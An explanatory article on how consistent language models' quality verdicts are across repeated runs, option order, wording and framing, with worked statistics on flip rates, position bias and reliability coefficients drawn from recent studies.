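# The consistency of language models' verdicts on books, arguments and artworks

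## What counts as a stable verdict, and why a model's answer can change

A language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that people use through a chat window. People ask them questions of taste as well as fact, such as whether a short story is good, whether an argument holds up, or which of two paintings is better. The answers usually sound settled. Developers also use language models to grade the output of other models on a large scale, a practice they call "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that these grades are now used to rank models, help train them and fill public leaderboards.

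A verdict is a model's judgment of the quality of a work or an argument, given as a number, a choice or a paragraph. It is stable if it stays the same under changes that don't affect that quality, such as asking again an hour later or reversing the order in which two works are presented. One answer isn't enough to establish that a verdict is stable.

Suppose a writer wants to send a magazine one of her two unpublished short stories, S and T. S is 3,000 words long and T is slightly shorter. She opens a new conversation with an assistant, pastes in S and then T, and asks which is better. The assistant chooses S and praises the restraint of its ending. Because neither story has been published, the model's training text contained no reviews of them or mentions of prizes for it to repeat. Its answer must have come from the two texts, the way she asked, the model's general habits, or chance.

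### How a model draws an answer

Chance affects a model's answers because of how the model generates text. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the process. The model writes one token at a time, and each token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It uses all the text so far, called the context, to compute a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. The softmax formula turns those scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then selects one token and adds it to the context, and the cycle repeats.

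The decoder can take the most likely token each time, but chat assistants ordinarily use sampling, which means drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. The software divides every raw score by the temperature before applying softmax. Hydari and Iqbal work through a simple example with four candidate tokens whose raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

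| Temperature | Score 2.5 | Score 1.35 | Score 1.0 | Score −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The scores are the same in every row. Only the readiness to pick something other than the favourite changes.

Suppose the writer asks for a one-letter answer, and only "S" and "T" have any real chance of coming up. Softmax then reduces to a short expression:

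P(S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/τ))

Here d is the raw score of "S" minus the raw score of "T", and τ is the temperature. When d is 0.5, the probability of "S" is about 62% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 0.5. At temperature 1, the model would therefore tell the writer that S is better in roughly six conversations out of ten, and that T is better in the other four. If she asked for reasons, it would give fluent ones either way, and they might not show how close the scores were.

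Longer answers leave more room for random variation. Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one early difference can change the rest of the text. If a review of T happens to open with the dialogue, the model writes the rest as a continuation of that opening. The same holds for "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this chain is also a sequence of tokens, so variation between chains may be only sampling over a longer stretch of text.

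### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

A model often gives different answers to the same question even with the temperature set to 0, which is the obvious remedy. The formula can't use 0, so software instead always picks the most likely token, which should produce the same answer every time.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation in a model's output to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits. With room for three, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250, and the remainder is lost. The result of a long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order depends on how many requests the server is handling together, because fast routines divide up the work differently for batches of different sizes, and the number of requests changes from moment to moment. Given exactly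 the same batch, the routines used in ordinary text generation return exactly the same numbers, so Thinking Machines rejects the popular explanation that the variation there comes from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) gives the same account and lists LLM-as-a-judge among the practices that wrongly assume a fixed output at temperature 0.

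These differences are usually too small to change which token ranks first. But when two tokens are nearly tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes, a tiny change in the numbers can reverse their order, and the text can diverge from that token on.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending one prompt, which asked about the physicist Richard Feynman, to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the team rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

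A near tie between "Queens" and "New York City" is harmless, but a close verdict is a near tie about something the reader cares about. Yagubyan tested such verdicts by having two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, repeatedly compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of repeated runs that do not give the most common verdict. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut it from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still split evenly on one task. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to batching and rounding. That is probably part of the cause, but the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. If the temperature-0 runs did the same, some of the remaining flips would be effects of order. The pairs were close by design and both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026,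 so the figures show that the effect exists but are weak evidence of its size in a current assistant.

A more serious problem with relying on temperature 0 is that it hides how strongly a model favors its answer. Rounding aside, a model that gives "S" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both answer "S" every time, so both look equally certain to a tester.

The leading models mostly no longer let developers choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting from any request in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra always does. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave temperature out, and AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says the previous version accepts only 1.0 or no value. OpenAI's restriction also covers token probabilities, which would have shown how close the model was to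 giving a different one-letter answer. To measure how firmly such a model favors a particular verdict, an outside tester has to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

### Each conversation starts afresh

A human critic who chose S last week remembers doing so, and will either stand by the choice or explain the change of mind. A model works only from its context and the numbers inside it, which training fixes and ordinary use does not change. When the writer opens a second conversation and pastes in the stories again, the model has no record of its first verdict. If the second verdict matches the first, the match comes from the probabilities of the possible answers, not from an effort to be consistent.

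Each answer from a fresh conversation (a "run") is a separate draw, but a second answer in the same conversation is not, because the first is in the context when the model writes it. Even a fresh conversation may include notes from earlier ones, which some applications store and insert into the context, so a tester should switch such features off. The company that provides the model may also replace it between runs. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on June 24, 2026 the company updated the model behind the name "chat-latest", which points to the Instant model in ChatGPT, so verdicts given under that name in May and July may come from different models.

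### The forms a verdict takes

The form instability takes depends on what the model has to produce. For a *single score*, the model rates one work alone on a numerical scale, and a small change, such as from 7 to 8, may mean very little. For a *pairwise choice*, the model picks the better of two works shown together, so any change is a reversal unless the tester allows ties.

The two forms can disagree within one model. When Yagubyan's two models scored the answers separately, 50 times each, the average gap between the two answers to a task was 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, on a ten-point scale, and neither answer scored reliably higher across the tasks. The same models still named winners when asked to choose. Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice creates differences. A milder interpretation is that side-by-side comparison may detect real differences that the separate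 scores couldn't show, because nearly all of them were close to the top of the scale, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4. Under either interpretation, "S is better" doesn't indicate how much better.

A *named favourite* answers an open question, such as which short story the assistant likes best, with no list to choose from. It is stable if the model keeps giving the same title. The writer cannot use this form because S and T are new to every model. A *prose review* is the hardest to compare, because two reviews can reach the same verdict with hardly a sentence in common, or match until the last line and disagree there. Hydari and Iqbal separate differences in wording from differences that alter what happens next. Applying this to reviews means reducing each one to a score or a preference before counting how many agree.

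### Four sources of change

The writer's verdict could change for four reasons.

- *Sampling*: she asks exactly the same thing again, and the draw (or, at temperature 0, the rounding) goes the other way.
- *Order*: she pastes in T before S. Many models show position bias, a tendency to favour an option because of where it stands; at the extreme, position lock, the model gives the same answer letter whatever stands behind it.
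- *Wording*: she asks which is "the stronger piece" instead of which is "better".
- *Framing*: she adds information alongside the stories, for instance that a student wrote S, or that she is proud of T.

Yagubyan's categories also include disagreement between different models. This matters to anyone choosing an assistant, but it is separate from whether one assistant's verdict is stable.

Sampling varies answers at random, so its effect on the overall tally shrinks as the number of runs grows. Order, wording and framing shift answers in a particular direction, so a thousand runs with S always first will still have the same bias. Sampling also makes the other three effects harder to test. Suppose an assistant returns S in 70% of runs whichever story comes first. A tester who asks once in each order will get two different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and may well blame the order,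 even though it had no effect. Testers therefore need to run each version of the question many times.

### Which changes should matter

If a model is asked which of two stories, S or T, is better, its answer should not depend on which one comes first, because order does not affect a story's quality. The answer can reasonably change if the model is asked which story suits a ten-year-old. S may be the better story and T the better choice for the child, in which case a model that chose S both times just to be consistent would be giving bad advice.

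In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a judge as a function of an item and a criterion. With the criterion held fixed, an edit to the item is "construct-preserving" if the correct verdict stays the same and "construct-changing" if it does not. A good judge keeps its verdict after the first kind of edit and changes it after the second. The same edit can be either kind, depending on the criterion. Making a passage more formal is irrelevant to whether a claim goes beyond its evidence, but relevant to a question about tone. The size of an edit does not determine its kind either, since changing two words about how many cases a claim covers can reverse the correct verdict, while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged.

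These definitions assume that a correct verdict exists. Chen and colleagues work on scientific claims, where human annotators can largely agree on whether an edit made a claim overreach. Such agreement is much harder to reach on short stories. The half of the scheme that covers irrelevant changes still applies, though, because the writer can be sure that swapping S and T is irrelevant without knowing which is better.

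It can be hard to tell whether a change in framing should change the verdict. Suppose a user asks an assistant which of two texts, S and T, is better. The fact that a famous novelist wrote S has no bearing on the answer, but the fact that a nine-year-old wrote it might, if the user wants to know how good it is for a nine-year-old. Similarly, the assistant has no reason to change its verdict if the user says she loves T, but it does have one if she correctly points out that the narrator of S contradicts herself on the second page. A fair test has to state the criterion in the question and vary only what that criterion makes irrelevant.

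### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measurement tracks what it is supposed to measure, in this case the quality of the work. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies measurement theory to models as judges and links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity.

An assistant that always chose the longer story would return S in every run, in either order and under any wording. It would be perfectly reliable, but the writer would learn nothing from it that she couldn't get from a word count. Chen and colleagues compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. Now suppose S deserves a 7 and another assistant scores it 5, 9, 6 and 8 in four runs. The scores average 7, so this assistant is measuring the right thing, but any one score could mislead her. Averaging more runs would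 reduce this scatter, but it wouldn't correct the first assistant's preference for length.

So a stable verdict can still be a bad one. But stability is part of what makes an opinion considered rather than merely stated, and it is far easier to check than quality. The writer can start by pasting the same two stories into a new conversation and asking again, which requires no expert or agreed standard of good fiction.

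## Repeating the same question: how much verdicts vary from run to run

The simplest way to test whether a verdict is consistent is to ask for it again. The tester keeps the model, prompt, settings and order of the works the same, starts a new conversation for each run, and records every answer. Any variation then comes from sampling or, at temperature 0, from rounding. The tester can measure it by counting how often a pairwise choice differs from the most common answer, or by calculating how widely the scores for a single work spread.

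### The flip rate

Yagubyan gives a formula for choices. If N runs produce n_A verdicts for one answer, n_B for the other and n_tie ties, then

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

Suppose the writer asks her question 20 times, always pasting S before T, and the assistant chooses S in 17 runs and T in 3. The flip rate is 1 − 17/20, or 15%.

The flip rate is lower than the chance that a rerun will contradict the run before it. If 85% of runs choose S and 15% choose T, the flip rate is 15%, but one run chooses S and the other T in 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of pairs. Asking again would therefore reverse the previous answer about one time in four.

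Twenty runs don't pin down the 85% very well either. A standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), breaks down here and gives an upper limit above 100%.) The writer can be fairly sure that the assistant isn't tossing a coin between her stories, at least with S first. She can't yet tell whether it would choose S in two conversations out of three or in nineteen out of twenty. If she went on to 100 runs and S won 85 of them, the interval would narrow to between 77% and 91%.

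The flip rate also tends to come out too low when there are only a few runs, and many published tests use only three. A model with no preference between two works gives the same answer all three times in a quarter of cases and splits two to one in the rest, so its average flip rate over three runs is 25%, when the true rate is 50%.

### Choices between two answers

Yagubyan's judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each made 50 choices on each of 29 tasks at temperature 1. Their average flip rate was 13.6%, but few tasks had a rate close to that. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while each judge's rate exceeded 20% on 8 of the 29 tasks. The highest rate, 56%, is possible only because a tie counts as a third outcome. On that task, GPT-4.1-mini answered "tie" in 22 runs and divided the other 28 between the two answers.

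If we apply the arithmetic from the writer's example to the rates for each task, a rerun would contradict the previous run at least 18% of the time for both judges. Yagubyan takes the average to mean that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, which is too low.

Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first, so sampling wasn't the only source of variation. With shuffling, a judge that had no randomness and always picked the first answer would choose each answer in about half its runs, and its flip rate would be 50%. Shuffling can't lower the flip rate, because the rate for all the runs together is never below the average of the rates for the two orders. So 13.6% is an upper limit on the flip rate due to sampling alone for these two judges.

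Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give some idea of how far below that ceiling the true figure may lie. They measured the effect of order alone by testing GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 on MT-Bench, a widely used collection of paired chatbot answers. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 12.7% of the pairs. In a test with shuffled order, each of those pairs would show a flip rate near 50%, which would add about six percentage points to the average. That is more than the 2.8% Yagubyan found for this model at temperature 0, and nearly half of the 13.3% at temperature 1. The two studies used different material, so this is only a rough estimate, but order probably accounts for a substantial part of Yagubyan's figure.

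The tasks that look most stable are also hard to interpret, because Yagubyan uses the letter A both for the answer shown first and for the answer that GPT-4o-mini wrote. If the counts refer to answers, a flip rate of zero means that the judge preferred the same text every time. If they refer to positions, it means that the judge always chose the same position, whichever text was there. The most stable verdicts in the study could therefore be its best or its worst, though the ceiling of 13.6% holds on either reading.

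Sampling alone can produce flip rates of this size in some models. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three judge models with downloadable weights, running each three times with the same prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, the most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In the other 38.7%, at least one of the three runs differed from the others, so the average flip rate was at least 12.9%. With only three runs, the true rate is probably higher.

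Haldar and Hockenmaier mainly report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score is 1 for a judge that always repeats its verdicts and 0 for one whose verdicts agree no better than random draws in the same proportions. The three judges scored 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 on MT-Bench. They scored higher, at 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, on a benchmark that asked whether a summary was consistent with its source. When they rated summaries on separate qualities, all three were much less reliable on fluency than the better two were on coherence or factual accuracy. This fits the idea that verdicts vary more when there is less in the text to check them against, though three models from one study are too few to establish it.

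Newer judges give more consistent verdicts when a question is repeated, at least at temperature 0. Norman and colleagues ran 16 models three to five times on each pair and found an average test-retest reliability (1 is perfect repetition) of 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on a harder benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 0.98 on both. These figures may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers switched off the reasoning that several of the models normally do before answering. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest reliability, 0.992, but also the strongest bias toward one position.

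Yagubyan also drew smaller samples from each set of 50 runs to work out how many runs it takes to find a model's usual verdict. A single run matched the majority of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. The majority of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 about 95%. But these are averages, and on the 15 tasks with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough to reach 95%.

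The number of runs needed depends on how often the model gives its most common answer. If one of two answers comes up in 85% of runs, it will be the majority answer in a set of five runs 97% of the time. If it comes up in only 55%, a 95% chance of it being the majority answer requires about 270 runs. So 11 runs is reasonable for a mixed collection of tasks, but a single task may need far fewer or far more. Taking the majority also identifies only the answer the model gives most often, which may still be wrong.

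### Why a choice looks firmer than the scores behind it

Yagubyan's judges were more consistent when comparing two answers directly than their separate scores for those answers would predict. They gave their usual verdict in about 86% of direct comparisons, but their scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. A single score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. With that much noise in both scores, the better answer would score higher only about 59% of the time if the true gap were 0.19 points, and 66% if it were 0.36. These figures are rough because they treat the average gap as typical and the noise as normally distributed, but both are well below 86%.

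Part of the explanation is probably that the average scores were already close to the top of the scale, which left little room to separate two good answers. Direct comparison may also introduce influences that separate scoring lacks, especially the order of the answers. If the letters Yagubyan uses do refer to positions, some of the apparent firmness is only a preference for one position.

Both of Yagubyan's prompts allowed the answer "tie", so calling these choices "forced" is a little strong. The judges made limited use of that option, though. GPT-4o-mini did not have "tie" as its most common answer on any task, and GPT-4.1-mini did on three.

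Even with perfect scales and no order effect, choices would look more decisive than scores. If two people whose heights differ by a centimetre stand back to back a hundred times, the same one will be taller every time. The consistency of a choice depends on how large the gap is *relative to the noise*, so a steady judge can make the same choice every time even when the difference is trivial. The writer's 17 out of 20 is evidence about which story the assistant tends to prefer. To learn whether it finds S much better or barely better, she would also need enough scores to average out the noise.

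### Scores for whole stories, and what Cronbach's alpha hides

In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories*, Otsuka (2025) had six models from spring 2025 act as literary critics and score ten new Japanese science fiction stories out of 100, in seven separate sessions on a single day. Otsuka wrote the stories with help from AI and had a model translate them into English. None had appeared in any model's training text.

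Otsuka summarised each model's consistency with Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that psychologists developed for tests with several questions, and treated each session as a question. Alpha ranged from 0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.00 for NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents. ChatGPT-4.5 scored 0.69, which Otsuka calls moderate.

That label makes a single session sound more dependable than it is. Cronbach's alpha measures the reliability of the *average of all the sessions*, and averaging removes noise. If k sessions spread their scores about equally, and the average correlation between two of them is r, then

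α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for r gives

r = α / (k − (k − 1)α)

For ChatGPT-4.5, with seven sessions, r = 0.69 / (7 − 6 × 0.69) = 0.24. If a user asks once, the scores from that session would explain only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in the next session's scores. Otsuka also reports the average rank correlation between sessions, which can be used to check the conversion.

| Model | Alpha, seven sessions | Correlation between two sessions, from alpha | Rank correlation in Otsuka |
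|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

The two columns of correlations agree closely, although rank and ordinary correlations can differ. Alpha can be misleading. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.81, which would count as good in many fields, but two of its sessions correlated at only about 0.4.

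Because alpha describes an average across sessions, it also rises with the number of sessions, even if the model's verdicts vary just as much from one session to the next. With 20 sessions, ChatGPT-4.5's correlation of 0.24 would produce an alpha of 0.86. Alpha would also stay the same if one session scored every story ten points higher than the others, even though a writer in that session would see 92 instead of 82.

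*Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) reports the same gap between one run and an average. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proposed solutions to a space-mission design problem five times each. Reliability was 0.748 for a single grading and 0.937 for the five-run average, exactly as the formula above predicts. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) had Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o rank the same poems repeatedly and treated the coefficients for averaged ratings as the most appropriate. That is reasonable for researchers who will use the averages, but a poet who asks only once needs the single-run coefficient.

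The models may have had stable taste despite Otsuka's low figures. The prompt banned tied scores and required at least ten points between the best story and the worst. The models also scored the ten stories similarly, with averages between 80.0 and 87.8. A model that judged four of them about equally good still had to rank them, and could easily rank them differently the next time.

The perfect 1.00 is at least as suspect as the 0.35. For NotebookLM's seven sessions to agree completely, all 60 scores in the last six had to match the first session. If each score had a 95% chance of repeating, and the scores varied independently, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Otsuka favours the explanation that NotebookLM ran with little or no randomness, but also lists cache reuse among the risks of running all the sessions in one day. A cache stores an answer and returns it when the same request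 comes in again. If that happened, Otsuka would have seen one set of scores seven times, and we could not infer from the 1.00 how the model would judge the stories afresh. Norman and colleagues turned off caching in their own repeated runs for this reason.

*What is Good?* (2026) reports a similar result with DeepSeek R1, which gave four of five texts in a "literary" tier the same score in all five runs. This could have causes other than caching. The paper tested work by writers including Gabriel García Márquez, and a model may give a high score to a writer whose reputation it learned from its training text. Scores near the top of a scale also have little room to vary. Either effect would make verdicts on classics look steadier than verdicts on unpublished stories.

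### Repeated reviews of the same scientific paper

Scientific papers are a good test case because reviewers have to weigh an argument as a whole and commit to a rating. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had current models review submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, before the conference made its decisions. The models rated each paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance), and Guo counted a 3 or 4 as a vote to accept.

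Guo ran four of the models a second time on a sample of up to 24 papers. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 each switched between rejecting and accepting one paper, Gemini 4 Hydrogen switched on three, and Gemini 3.8 Flash switched on five. The models also estimated where each paper would rank among all submissions. For the Opus models, these estimates correlated at 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. They were much steadier than the verdicts of most of Otsuka's critics, though the papers probably differed more than Otsuka's stories did.

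However, the rating scale makes these results look more consistent than they are, because 473 of the 475 ratings across all 20 models in the study were a 2 or a 3. Opus 5.5 gave 21 of its 24 papers a 2, and a reviewer that assigned ratings at random in those proportions would agree with itself on 78% of papers. Opus 5.5 agreed with itself on 23 of 24, or 96%, which is considerably better than chance, but random rating would still produce most of that agreement. The ranking estimates are better evidence of stability because they use a finer scale.

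Changing the version of the model had a far larger effect than repeating the run. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, Opus 4.6 voted to accept 62% and Opus 5.5 voted to accept 10%. Opus 5.5 rejected 95 papers that Opus 4.6 had accepted, and accepted none that Opus 4.6 had rejected. Anthropic released the two versions only seven months apart, so a writer who repeats a question should record the model version with each answer.

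The amount of variation also differed between models in *Style over Substance?* (2026), so no single figure describes how much AI reviews vary. Several models reviewed the same 10 papers 10 times each. The standard deviation of the ratings for one paper was about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.85 for GLM-4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the ratings are normally distributed, two reviews of the same paper would differ by about 1.4 points on average with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and by about 0.6 with GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

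*APRES* (2026) ran the same model twice on a set of papers and found that the two sets of decisions agreed more closely than those of two human committees. The comparison favors the model, because the two committees consist of different people, who can each be consistent and still disagree.

### The closer the works, the less stable the verdict

The best evidence on when a current model's verdicts hold comes from *PixelBench* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of pixel art, which artists make one coloured square at a time on a small grid. GPT-6 Astra scored 144 pictures, 12 for each of 12 tasks, from 0 to 100, then scored each one three more times in fresh conversations. The scores for a picture had an average standard deviation of 1.9 points, and 88% of repeated scores were within five points of each other.

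Hong and colleagues then compared pairs of pictures made for the same task and checked whether the picture that scored higher in an earlier round also scored higher in a later one. They report the results for all pairs whose scores differed by more than a given amount. Subtracting one group from the next shows how often the order held within each range of score differences.

| Gap in the earlier round | Comparisons | Order reversed in the later round |
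|---|---|---|
| 0–2 points | 549 | about 24% |
| 3–4 points | 318 | about 14% |
| 5–9 points | 539 | about 9% |
| 10 points or more | 970 | 0.3% |

Over all pairs the reversal rate was 9.7%, but it depended heavily on the size of the gap between the two items. At gaps of ten points or more, the order held or became a tie in 99.7% of comparisons. At two points or less, the order reversed in about a quarter of comparisons, and a tie appeared or disappeared in more than a quarter. The same model on the same day can therefore be very reliable on widely separated pairs and of little use on close ones. The test conditions were also favourable, since GPT-6 Astra ran at a high reasoning setting, with instructions on what to weigh and a reference image for comparison. Verdicts might well vary more if the model were simply asked for its opinion.

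Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, found the same pattern in direct choices. They processed ten photographs in seven ways each and asked six models to choose the better image in every pair of versions, three times at temperature 1. On overall quality, the winner changed between two runs in 1.3% of the 210 pairs for Claude Opus 4.6, 7.6% for GPT-5.2, 10.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13.0% for InternVL-3.5, a model with downloadable weights. Choices tended to change when the two images differed only subtly. Four of the six models were less stable on overall quality than on contrast alone, which suggests that a broad question can add noise, but Claude and InternVL were more stable on overall quality.

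Mehmood and colleagues do not mention swapping the order of the two images, so part of this consistency may come from a preference for one position. Their test was also about technical image quality, which is a narrower question than whether a picture is good art.

When a model answers with one letter, the flip rate rises quickly as the gap between the raw scores for "S" and "T" shrinks. Under the softmax formula at temperature 1, the writer's 85% corresponds to a gap of about 1.7. Halving the gap would raise the flip rate from 15% to 30%, and doubling it would cut the rate to 3%. A model that reasons at length before answering won't follow this curve exactly, but the shape should be similar.

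Yagubyan's comparison of "easy" and "hard" tasks doesn't add further support, because Yagubyan defined difficulty by the flip rate itself. The 14 easy tasks, with an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the 15 hard ones, with 23.6%, therefore had to differ. The individual tasks are more informative. On one of the three writing tasks, GPT-4o-mini split 56% to 44%, while GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 runs, and it was the one GPT-4o-mini gave less often. The same pair of texts can therefore be close for one judge and far apart for another.

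The same caution applies to the pixel art, where the gaps come from GPT-6 Astra's own scores. A low flip rate means the model reliably tells two works apart, but it doesn't show what the model bases the distinction on.

As a control, the writer could ask the assistant 20 times to choose between S and a copy of S with its last page missing. If it chooses the complete story every time, it can at least detect an obvious flaw, and the three votes for T in her original test suggest that it finds S and T fairly close. If the damaged copy wins a few runs, she should put little weight on the 17 votes for S. But even a perfect result would prove little if the complete story always came first, because the assistant might favor whichever story it reads first. That bias could also explain the 17 votes for S, which came first in all 20 runs of her original test.

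## Changing the order of the options and of the questions

The writer opens 20 more conversations and pastes in T before S. The assistant chooses S in 9 of them, compared with 17 of 20 when S came first. If order had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

Asking in both orders, which researchers call counterbalancing, separates the model's tendency to choose S from its tendency to choose whichever story comes first. Her first 20 runs had mixed the two together. Over all 40 runs, S won 17 + 9 = 26 (65%), and the story that came first won 17 + 11 = 28 (70%).

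The softmax formula puts both tendencies on one scale. At temperature 1, the raw score for "S" minus the raw score for "T" is 1.73 with S first and −0.20 with T first. If the two tendencies simply add, the preference for S is the average of these differences, 0.77, and the advantage of coming first is half the gap between them, 0.97. Coming first therefore counts for slightly more than being S. The preference for S is also less certain than it looked, because the 95% Wilson interval for 26 wins in 40 runs is 49.5% to 77.9%. That includes 50%, so she can't rule out that the assistant has no preference.

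### What a single swap can show

Many published tests ask only once in each order. If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the judge can pick the same story both times, whichever story comes first both times, or whichever comes second both times. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a judge keeps its choice after a swap (position consistency) separately from whether it favours one position overall (preference fairness). The writer's case shows why both measures are needed. The table compares her assistant, taking the rates she observed as exact, with one that picks S in 65% of runs whichever story comes first.

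| Result of one swap | Writer's assistant | Same lean toward S, no position bias |
|---|---|---|
| S both times | 38% | 42% |
| T both times | 8% | 12% |
| First story both times | 47% | 23% |
| Second story both times | 7% | 23% |

The verdict changes in about half of all swaps for both assistants (54% and 46%), so the evidence of position bias is the imbalance between 47% and 7%. Without position bias, those two shares would be equal. In general, the difference between them equals the effect of order on S's share of the vote, here 85% − 45% = 40 points.

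*BayesJudge* (2026) gives these counts for three judges that compared summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 pairs on which order affected its answer. It chose the second summary both times in 794 of them and the first both times in just one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second position, by 273 to 27. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such pairs and was much closer to balance, at 68 to 38. (The remaining pairs fitted neither pattern.)

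### Tie, discard or average

The usual advice is to accept a verdict if it stays the same when the two options are swapped, and to record a tie otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats this advice. The rule is cautious, but a recorded tie can then mean either that the two works are equally good or that the judge didn't distinguish between them.

A judge that favors one position can distort a ranking built on its verdicts. *DynT2I-Eval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks image generators partly with a model that checks which of two pictures better matches a text description. The model judges each pair in both orders, and a tie counts as half a win for each side. When a batch of comparisons comes out even, the ranking system moves the two generators' ratings 5% of the way toward their average and reduces the uncertainty attached to each by 2%. A judge that always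 picked the first picture would produce only ties, so the ratings of a good generator and a bad one would move closer together while the uncertainty attached to them fell.

Discarding the disagreements makes the remaining verdicts look too firm. S won only 65% of the writer's runs, but it won 82% of the swaps in which the judge picked the same story both times. Discarding also removes the close pairs first, so a judge that can handle only easy comparisons can end up with an excellent record.

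Averaging over both orders gives 65%, and so does counting each tie as half a win. This is the best single estimate of the assistant's lean toward S, because each story gets the advantage of the first position equally often. But both assistants in the table average 65%, so the writer can't see from the average alone that one of them has a strong position bias.

### How averaging makes a locked model look neutral

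In the extreme case, called position lock, a model always chooses the option in the same position, so the average over both orders contains no information about its preferences. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) compares such a model to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will have chosen each option half the time, and the examiner may mistake this for balanced judgement.

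Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas that set one value against another, such as loyalty against fairness, with no rule to settle the answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order. They summarised the answers with an index of how concentrated a model's choices are, which they call extremity:

extremity = average over all dilemmas of 2 × |P(v₁) − 0.5|

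Here P(v₁) is the share of the 40 runs that chose a designated side of the dilemma. A model that always takes the same side of each dilemma scores 1, and one that splits evenly on every dilemma scores 0. The writer's 65% would give a score of 0.30.

A model can score low on the index either because its opinions are mild or because it keeps choosing the same letter. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.34, answered "B" to a dilemma about fairness in all 20 runs in each order. "B" stood for opposite sides in the two orders, so P(v₁) was exactly 0.5 and the dilemma added nothing to the index. Claude Fable 5 switched letters when the options switched and took the same side in 93% of its runs.

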